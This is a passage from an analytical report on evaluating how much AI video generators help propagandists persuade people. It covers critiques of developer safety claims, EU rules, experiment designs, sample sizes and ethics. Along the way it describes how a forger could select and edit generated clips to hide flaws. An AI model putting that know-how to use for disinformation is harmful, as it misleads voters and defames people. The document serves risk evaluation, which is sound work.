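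Google described Veo 3 as "generally prone" to hallucinations that reveal its videos as fake, which is a claim about the model's typical output. If nine clips in ten had an obvious flaw, the description would be accurate, but a forger could still expect two clean clips from 20 attempts. For the description to be evidence of low risk, Google would also need to report how often a determined user gets a clean clip.

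The argument is reasonable for some of the dangers Google was discussing, but it becomes much weaker when people apply it to political disinformation. Training data for harmful robots would presumably take thousands of clips, so checking them by hand would be slow. Hacking tutorials usually need legible commands on the screen, and because Veo 3 renders text poorly in nearly every attempt, trying again helps little. But for a viral video that raises money, a single success could be enough.

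Google observed that Veo 3 favoured cinematic footage, a tendency that is harder to classify. A forger can use ordinary software to cut a clip to one shot and add grain or camera shake. Undoing a dramatic camera angle is much harder, so the forger would have to keep generating clips until one had a plain angle.

The claim that other tools do better could be true even if Veo's videos were flawless, because it also depends on what the other tools can do. Suppose a forger wants a video of a finance minister announcing that the banks will close on Monday. A general video generator makes perfect footage of the minister, but the forger can't control what he says. A dedicated tool makes equally perfect footage with the right words, so the general generator adds nothing for this forger.

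This is a better kind of argument, but it applies only to people who can get the dedicated tool and know how to use it. Somebody with only a phone and ten minutes may have nothing better than a text post or an old clip with a false caption, so a mediocre video generator could still give them uplift.

The comparison also covers only one type of fake. Dedicated deepfake tools replace faces and voices, so they can't fabricate a warehouse fire. Someone faking a fire could use computer graphics or real footage of a different fire, but Google didn't compare Veo with either.

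Progress could also undermine this argument. Veo 3, for example, had poor control over speech, a weakness Omni Flash may not share. Dedicated tools have presumably improved too, so Google would have to repeat the comparison to find out whether the gap has closed.

### What European rules require of testers

European Union rules address both selection and progress, although they may not apply to most video generators. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet the safety requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers can show compliance by other adequate means.

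The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. It covers the risk that a model *enables* such distortion, which seems to include a person posting generated video. Google DeepMind's danger threshold seems to leave out that case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must always assess this risk and three others.

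Several of the Code's requirements are relevant to this question, although the Code doesn't discuss flawed video. The right-hand column below gives a natural reading of each requirement for a video generator.

| Requirement | What it would mean for a video generator |
|---|---|
| Get as much out of the model as the relevant misusers could | Give testers as many attempts and as much editing as a forger would use |
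| Match the tools that people are expected to use with the model | Let testers use the video editors that people commonly combine with it |
| Make sure that results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test | Check, for instance, how far the test differs from watching on a phone |
| Leave a safety margin for later improvements and for tests that miss some of the model's abilities | Don't rely on flaws that may soon disappear |
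| Include at least five random samples from each test in the report to the regulator | Show typical clips as well as the best ones |

The Code's first requirement refers to *relevant* misusers, so the Code is compatible with both sides of the argument. A developer could defend testing unselected clips if it is worried about content farms, but not if it is worried about a foreign intelligence service.

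Developers must also define measurable tiers of risk for harmful manipulation. The Code allows other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that developers must always assess, which include manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

Whether the Code applies to a video generator depends partly on how much computation went into training it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a text-to-video model can count as general-purpose AI if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). But according to Commission guidance on the Code, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk". Under the AI Act, models are presumed to pose such risk above 10²⁵ operations, 100 times as many, and the Commission can also designate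 smaller models. Companies seldom publish these figures for video generators, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model exceeds the threshold.

The Act also ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a model that only makes excellent video may not qualify. The rules could still reach generated video indirectly. If an advanced language model plans propaganda and uses a separate video generator to make the shots, the language model's developer should arguably test the two together, since testers' tools have to match those that people are expected to use.

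The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The public may learn little from this about how companies test for manipulation, because developers who follow the Code send their full reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

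### What a test with flawed fakes can establish

A test with flawed fakes can set a lower bound on how much a forger could persuade people. Suppose that unselected clips of the mayor lower her honesty rating by an average of 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with people who saw nothing. A forger could post the same clips and have the same effect. A forger who posted only some of them would have at least that effect on average, as long as they chose no worse than at random.

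This reasoning holds under a few conditions:

- The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, and they use the low end of the margin of error as the bound instead of the average itself.
- The real audience resembles the participants and watches about as much of the clip. Otherwise the bound applies only to people who pay the same attention.
- The forger's message is about as believable and as damaging as the one in the test.
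- The forger can get the clip past the generator's filters and post it without a label that the participants didn't see.

A small effect doesn't set an upper bound in the same way. Suppose ten clips lower the mayor's rating by an average of 0.1 points, but nine had visible flaws and no effect, while the tenth was clean and lowered her rating by a full point. The average is correct, but a forger would post only the tenth clip and do ten times as much damage. The test would support the claim that this model's typical clips hardly persuade people like the participants, but not the claim that the model is of little use to a propagandist. It would tell us even less about the next version.

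The test also doesn't measure uplift unless the researchers test an alternative. If a written accusation lowers the mayor's rating by 0.5 points and flawed clips lower it by 0.4, a cleaner clip might still be more persuasive than the text. If the flawed clips lower it by 0.6, the uplift over text is at least 0.1 points, provided that the written accusation was as persuasive as a competent propagandist could make it.

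## How should the persuasive uplift of a video generator be measured?

A fair test of a video generator would compare the best clip someone could make with it to the best message they could produce without it. No evaluation has done this yet, but researchers who study persuasion by chatbots have solved most of the practical problems, and their methods would work for video with a few changes.

### Defining uplift

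Uplift is the difference between two averages:

uplift = average outcome with the generator − average outcome with the best alternative

The outcome is whatever the propagandist wants to change, such as people's rating of a mayor's corruption on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages cover everybody who receives the message, including people who ignore it.

A video generator's persuasive uplift depends on who uses it, how much money and time they have, who sees the video, and what the user wants viewers to think or do. An activist with $50 and a free weekend may gain a lot if the only alternative is a text post, while an intelligence agency that already employs film-makers may gain little from the same model. Researchers should therefore state the actor, budget, audience and goal when they report uplift.

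Uplift can be negative in an experiment if the generated clips persuade people less than the alternative, such as a text post. But somebody who has a generator can still write the text post, so the generator's practical uplift in that case is zero. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement. It uses "treatment effect" instead, which can be positive, negative or zero, and recommends that researchers define exactly what they will estimate before they collect data.

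### The answer depends on the comparator

Suppose a forger makes a clean clip of a mayor taking a bribe, and people who watch it rate her 2.5 points more corrupt than people who saw no message. The table uses invented figures to show the clip's uplift over four comparators.

| Comparator | Effect of the comparator | Uplift of the generated clip |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 2.5 |
| A fake made with older tools | 1.2 | 1.3 |
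| The same accusation as text | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Decontextualized video | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The 2.5 in the top row is the clip's persuasive effect. It would equal the uplift only for someone with no other way to spread the accusation. The decontextualized video might be real footage of the mayor accepting an envelope of raffle tickets, with a caption that calls it a bribe. A forger who has this footage gains only 0.5 points from the generator. Most forgers won't have it, so their best alternative is text and their uplift is 1.0.

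Real experiments show the same pattern. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, chatbots changed people's views on British policies by about 13 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did. They beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, elite debaters by 4.6, and the same debaters after coaching by 4.1. Any of these figures could be reported as the chatbots' advantage.

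Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Relative to an unrelated video, the chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots' uplift over the campaign video was therefore 6.8 points, about a third of their uplift over the unrelated video.

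The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page. They instead used an estimate of 9.7 points from an earlier experiment, which fell to 5.9 points when they adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. Because an estimate borrowed from another study can be very inaccurate, it is much safer to test the generator and the alternative in the same experiment.

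The video should also be compared with a strong alternative. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends giving people in the baseline group the tools they would normally have, so that the baseline isn't artificially weak. Someone writing a text post would now normally have a chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), participants who read a 200-word message written by a language model moved about 7 points towards its position. A video that is more persuasive than a dull transcript might not be more persuasive than a message like that.

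Researchers can also make the alternative look too good by choosing the one with the highest score after they see the results. If three alternatives are equally persuasive, one will probably score higher by luck, and a comparison with that one will understate the uplift. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the main alternative in a pilot study with different participants.

If the comparison is a fake made with "older tools", the study also needs to date those tools. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines for judging AI risk, including the technology of an earlier year, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They warn that small increases can accumulate unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving. If each of five new generators adds 0.4 points to the one before, developers can truthfully report a small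 uplift each time, even though the total has reached 2 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

Reporting two figures would solve this. A comparison with the tools of a fixed year, such as 2021, would show how much AI has added altogether, and a comparison with the best tools available today would show how much the new model adds.

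### A randomized experiment

The following design would measure uplift for accusations against a local politician:

1. Hire actors to play ten invented officials, and get their consent to appear in fakes. Write one plausible and one far-fetched accusation against each official.
2. Turn each accusation into videos with different levels of flaws, without changing the script. Make the comparators too: a text post, a decontextualized video and a fake made with older tools.
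3. Show the videos to a small separate group to check that the flaws really differ.
4. Publish the analysis plan, including the version of the model, the number of attempts behind each clip and the main comparison.
5. Show each participant a short, neutral profile of one official and ask for a first opinion.
6. Assign each participant at random to one message about that official, or to an unrelated video. Tell a random half of those who watch the main clips that AI made them.
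7. Ask what participants think of the official and whether the accusation is true. Then ask whether they would share the message, and only at the end whether it looked fake.
8. Debrief everybody, and contact them again some weeks later.

The unrelated video takes up the same time and attention as the other messages, so any difference in opinion should come from the messages' content.

For the main clips, the researchers need four levels of flaws:

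| Level | How to make it | Whom or what it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Use the first clip from each prompt | A content farm that posts whatever it gets |
| Selected output | Choose the best of 20 attempts | A patient forger |
| Selected and edited output | Choose the best of 20, then spend an hour cropping, cutting and repairing it | A patient forger with editing skills |
| Real footage | Film the actor performing the script | A future generator with no visible flaws |

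The "real" footage is staged, with invented officials and crimes, but it was recorded by a camera and has no generation artifacts. It therefore gives a ceiling for what a generator could gain by removing its flaws. A generator could still be more persuasive than this footage, because it can also show things that a small film crew couldn't stage, such as a burning parliament.

Researchers have already used most of these methods to prepare clips. For *Synthetic Realities*, designers made several candidates for each condition and kept the best. Xue and colleagues tested 58 candidate videos on 100 people, who each classified 12 of them as real or generated and rated how eerie each one felt. The researchers used these results, about 20 opinions per video, to choose the 42 videos for their main study. A persuasion experiment could use a similar pilot, but it shouldn't drop a "typical" clip for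 looking too good or too bad, because the remaining clips would no longer be typical.

The best of 20 clips might have a more convincing facial expression or a better camera angle as well as fewer flaws. A forger would benefit from those improvements too, so they belong in an estimate of risk, but they make it hard to tell whether flaws themselves reduce persuasion. To test that, researchers could take a clean clip and use editing software to add a sixth finger, leaving everything else the same.

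### Why one clip per condition isn't enough

Some clips will persuade more than others for reasons unrelated to flaws. Suppose that clips' effects vary around the average for their condition with a standard deviation of 1 point. If each of two conditions uses a single clip, and the two clips are unrelated, this variation adds a standard error of about 1.4 points to the difference between the conditions. Recruiting more viewers can't reduce this error, but using ten clips in each condition cuts it to about 0.45 points.

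Using the same script for every version of a message also helps, because a particularly damaging accusation then increases the effect of the text, the flawed clip and the clean clip alike.

### Plausibility and labels

The experiment uses both plausible and far-fetched accusations because viewers look harder for flaws when a message surprises them, as the Pelosi deepfakes suggested.

Showing some viewers a label measures how much a platform could reduce the harm by telling people that a video is AI-generated. Forgers don't label their fakes, so the main estimate of uplift should come from viewers who saw no label. Labeling the staged footage too would show how the label affects viewers when there are no flaws to find. That label would be false, so the researchers would have to tell participants afterwards.

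The wording of a disclosure matters too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures in conversations about 60 British policy issues. An AI label had only a small effect on persuasion, but disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade reduced persuasion on every issue, by at least 2 points. The statistical model pulls the estimates for individual issues towards one another, so the effect may vary more than these results suggest. Even so, "AI-generated" and "made to change your mind" are clearly different treatments, and an experiment on fake video could include both.

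### Why viewers' own reactions can't define the groups

Researchers can separate the effect of visible flaws from other differences between videos by randomly assigning people to see a flawed or a clean version of the same message, so that similar groups see each version. Comparing flawed and clean AI videos collected from social media would cost less, but the clean ones could persuade more people for other reasons. Somebody who removes a sixth finger probably also writes a better caption and chooses a more believable story.

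Showing everybody the flawed clip and then comparing viewers who noticed the flaws with viewers who missed them undoes the random assignment. As an extreme example, suppose that half the participants are wary people who rate the mayor's honesty at 50 out of 100, and the other half are trusting people who rate it at 70. The flawed clip changes nobody's mind, and all the wary people notice the flaw but none of the trusting people do. Viewers who noticed the flaw would then rate the mayor 20 points lower than viewers who missed it, even though the clip had no effect on either group.

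| Group | Average honesty rating |
|---|---|
| Everybody who saw no clip | 60 |
| Saw the clip and noticed the flaw | 50 |
| Saw the clip and missed the flaw | 70 |
| Everybody who saw the clip | 60 |

A researcher who compares the noticers with the people who saw no clip will conclude that the clip lowered the mayor's rating by 10 points. If the researcher instead drops the noticers because the fake "didn't work" on them, the clip will seem to have raised the rating by 10 points. Only comparing everyone who saw the clip with everyone who didn't gives the right answer of zero.

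Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers often distort their results without realizing it when they sort, drop or statistically adjust participants based on something the experiment may have affected.

To find out whether flaws protect observant viewers more, researchers can test how well each participant spots flaws in unrelated clips a few weeks before the main experiment. The messages in the main experiment can't have affected those scores, so researchers can safely group people by them. The gap between the two sessions also makes the test less likely to put participants on the lookout for fakes.

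### What to ask, and when

Factual belief and attitude need separate questions. Participants could rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the official took the money and, separately, how honest the official is. Someone may think the bribe probably never happened and still trust the official less. The belief question should explicitly ask what participants think is true, since some will otherwise report what the message claimed.

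The detection question comes last because asking it makes people suspicious, as Groh and his colleagues' experiments suggest. If participants answered it first, they might revise their opinion of the official before the researchers could measure it. Asking it last may distort the detection figures, because people who have just called the official corrupt may be reluctant to admit that the video was fake. But an error in those figures is less serious than an error in the estimate of persuasion.

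Intended sharing is easy to measure, but it only records what participants say they will do. It would be better to also measure something they actually do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address after talking to a chatbot. In their second experiment, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. For example, a strategy based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign.

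Across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the correlation between a version's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing was only 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The result is a good reason to measure both attitudes and actions, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated.

The follow-up matters because persuasion fades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that an effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9 after a median of ten months. Nearly 70% of the participants answered that follow-up.

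Some people will drop out even on the first day, which biases the comparison if one kind of message drives more of them away. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues lost 2% to 4% of their participants after assigning them to groups, and the losses differed slightly between groups. Their main findings held when they assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

### How many people the experiment needs

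The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits how often the experiment will find a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. SD is the standard deviation of the ratings, and 25 is a reasonable figure for opinions on a 100-point scale.

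A difference of 2 points is a sensible target. Wittenberg and his colleagues found that real political advertisements persuaded people by 0.08 standard deviations more as video than as text, which is 2 points if the standard deviation is 25. The formula then gives:

*n* = 2 × 7.85 × 625 / 4 ≈ 2,450

*The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on personalized AI scenarios about policy risks, had a target of 300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations with the same power and significance level. The formula gives a nearly identical number, 297. An effect of 0.08 is about a third as large, so detecting it takes more than eight times as many people.

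Asking for an opinion before the message reduces the number. If the first opinion has a correlation of *r* with the final one, the researchers can adjust for it and multiply the sample by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8:

2,450 × (1 − 0.8²) = 2,450 × 0.36 ≈ 880

| Difference to detect | No first opinion | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,450 | 1,840 | 880 |
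| 1 point | 9,800 | 7,400 | 3,500 |
| 0.5 points | 39,200 | 29,400 | 14,100 |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for a well-known politician or a familiar policy. It may be too high for an invented official, because a participant who has read only a short profile has no settled opinion. Inventing the officials makes the experiment safer but could require two or three times as many participants.

The full design has 23 groups. Four levels of flaws, two kinds of accusation and the presence or absence of a label make 16. The three comparators, each with two kinds of accusation, add six, and a group that watches an unrelated video adds one. With 880 people in each group, the experiment needs about 20,000 participants. That is a large sample, but Chen, Kalla and Le had 19,145 participants, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977. A developer with less money could leave out the label,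 which would remove eight groups.

These numbers are enough for comparing two groups, but not for showing that one difference is larger than another. To test whether flaws reduce a far-fetched video's effect by 2 points more than a plausible video's, researchers need four groups instead of two, with twice as many people in each. If the gap is only 1 point, they need four times as many people as for a 2-point gap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists tests with too few participants among the common threats to AI experiments.

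It also recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, since false alarms could mislead a young field. This would raise the 880 to about 1,500. The stricter level makes sense for a claim that generators are dangerously persuasive, but a developer could misuse it, because it also makes it easier to report that an experiment found no significant uplift.

### How a sound experiment could reach the wrong verdict

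Suppose a company runs an experiment with no mistakes in its randomization or its statistics. A text post moves people by 1.5 points, and the typical output of the company's generator moves them by 1.0. The uplift is:

1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5

The company concludes that its generator is no help to propagandists. But a forger who selects and edits the clips can move people by 2.5 points:

2.5 − 1.5 = +1.0

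The company measured the wrong clips, and a larger sample would only have made it more confident in the wrong answer.

It should instead report uplift at every level of flaws, with the effort that each level took:

| Clips | Effort for each clip | Effect | Uplift over text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output | One attempt | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Selected output | Best of 20 | 2.1 | +0.6 |
| Selected and edited output | Best of 20, plus an hour of editing | 2.5 | +1.0 |
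| Real footage | A day of filming | 2.7 | +1.2 |

A reader worried about content farms can use the top row, and one worried about a determined forger can use the third. The bottom row shows how much worse things could get as generators improve. In this example, a patient forger already gets nearly all the benefit of flawless video, so better generators would mainly help people who don't select or edit their clips. If the edited clips had moved people by only 1.6 points, their small uplift would be much less reassuring, because the next model could increase it to 1.2.

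Each figure also needs a margin of error. With 880 people in each group and a correlation of 0.8, the margin on a difference is about 1.4 points either way. The experiment couldn't distinguish an uplift of −0.5 from one of +0.9, and even the +1.0 could be due to chance. To detect an uplift of 1 point reliably, the company would need about 3,500 people in each group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state clearly what an uplift experiment has the power to detect. For a safety decision, the top of the range given by the margin of error is often more useful than the middle.

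*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template for stating a result, and a claim that doesn't fit it probably claims too much. For a video generator, a result might read: "Among American adults in an online survey, seeing selected and edited clips from this version of the model raised belief in an invented accusation by 1.0 point (margin of error 0.7) compared with reading it as text, measured immediately afterwards." This wording makes it clear that the result doesn't cover Indian voters, next year's model or opinions a month later.

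### What a survey experiment misses

**Reach** could matter more than persuasiveness. Suppose a text post shifts its readers' opinions by 1.5 points and 100,000 people read it. A flawed video shifts its viewers' opinions by only 1.0 point, but 200,000 people watch it because video attracts more attention. Multiplying the effect by the audience gives 150,000 for the text and 200,000 for the video, so the video has negative uplift per viewer but a larger total effect. Researchers pay survey participants to look at whatever they are shown, so a survey can't measure this advantage. Researchers could estimate it separately by putting harmless posts in a simulated feed and recording which ones people stop to view.

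**Repetition** is also hard to study in one session. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, followed 4,716 young American adults from before the 2024 election until after it. They encouraged people to follow particular video creators for five months and paid some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed. The paid participants typically watched 11 to 15 videos by each creator. Progressive creators shifted political views by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, generally more than similar messages sent by text and email did.

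People who followed creators with no political content became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because the quizzes made them spend more time on social media, where right-leaning content was doing well. A single-session survey would have missed this shift. But the creators were real people who earned their followers' trust over months, so the results may not apply to anonymous fakes.

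Cost determines how many messages a propagandist can make. A generator that adds nothing to the effect of each clip can still provide uplift if it lets somebody make 100 clips for the price of one. Researchers could account for this by giving volunteers a fixed budget and a deadline, letting a random half use the generator, and showing everything the volunteers make to an audience. This would measure what the generator adds for a real user, after accounting for time wasted on bad prompts, but it would also mean training volunteers to make disinformation.

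**Targeting** means giving different people different messages. Someone could use a generator to make the same accusation against 50 mayors in 50 towns, with each town's own streets in the background. An experiment that shows everybody the same clip can't measure the benefit of targeting. Evidence from text suggests the benefit may not be large. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, personalization added less than half a point on average to the chatbots' effect. But those chatbots adapted their arguments to each person, which is different from showing people a street they recognize.

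### Ethical limits

An experiment on deceptive video has to deceive people, and the most realistic version would do the most harm. Posting fake videos of a real mayor on social media would measure reach, repetition and persuasion at once, but it would also defame her and could affect an election. Covert experiments can cause outrage even without fake video. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with members of a Reddit forum who had not agreed to take part. The forum's announcement called it an "unauthorized experiment", and the researchers stopped it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later examined the persuasive tactics of the AI accounts.

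Akbulut and colleagues found a safer way to test manipulation. They invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements in their experiments, and they stopped participants in the policy experiments from leaving the browser window to look the charities up. Afterwards, participants watched a video that explained the deception and had to take a quiz on it. A video experiment could do the same with its invented officials. It could also tell people when they sign up that some of what they see may be false, although this would probably make them a little more suspicious than usual.

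Debriefing participants conflicts with measuring the video's lasting effect. If researchers reveal the truth on the first day, a month later they can measure only the effect that remains after a correction. If they wait, participants spend a month believing a lie. Waiting is easier to justify when the lie is about an official who doesn't exist, and an ethics board could reasonably allow it for a minor accusation but not for a false claim about vaccines or voting. A compromise would be to delay the debriefing for a random part of the sample, and for no longer than necessary.

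Even a prompt debriefing may not remove all of a fake video's influence, since some has persisted despite warnings about deepfakes. A quiz can test whether people understood the correction, but not whether it changed their opinion. Researchers should therefore ask the original questions again after the debriefing and compare the answers with those of people who never saw the fake.

The researchers would also end up with a collection of fakes that they know are persuasive. Other scientists need to see the clips to check the work, but publishing the most persuasive ones with their prompts would give propagandists a method already shown to work. The researchers could publish the scripts, the questions and the data, and share the clips only with people who explain why they need them.
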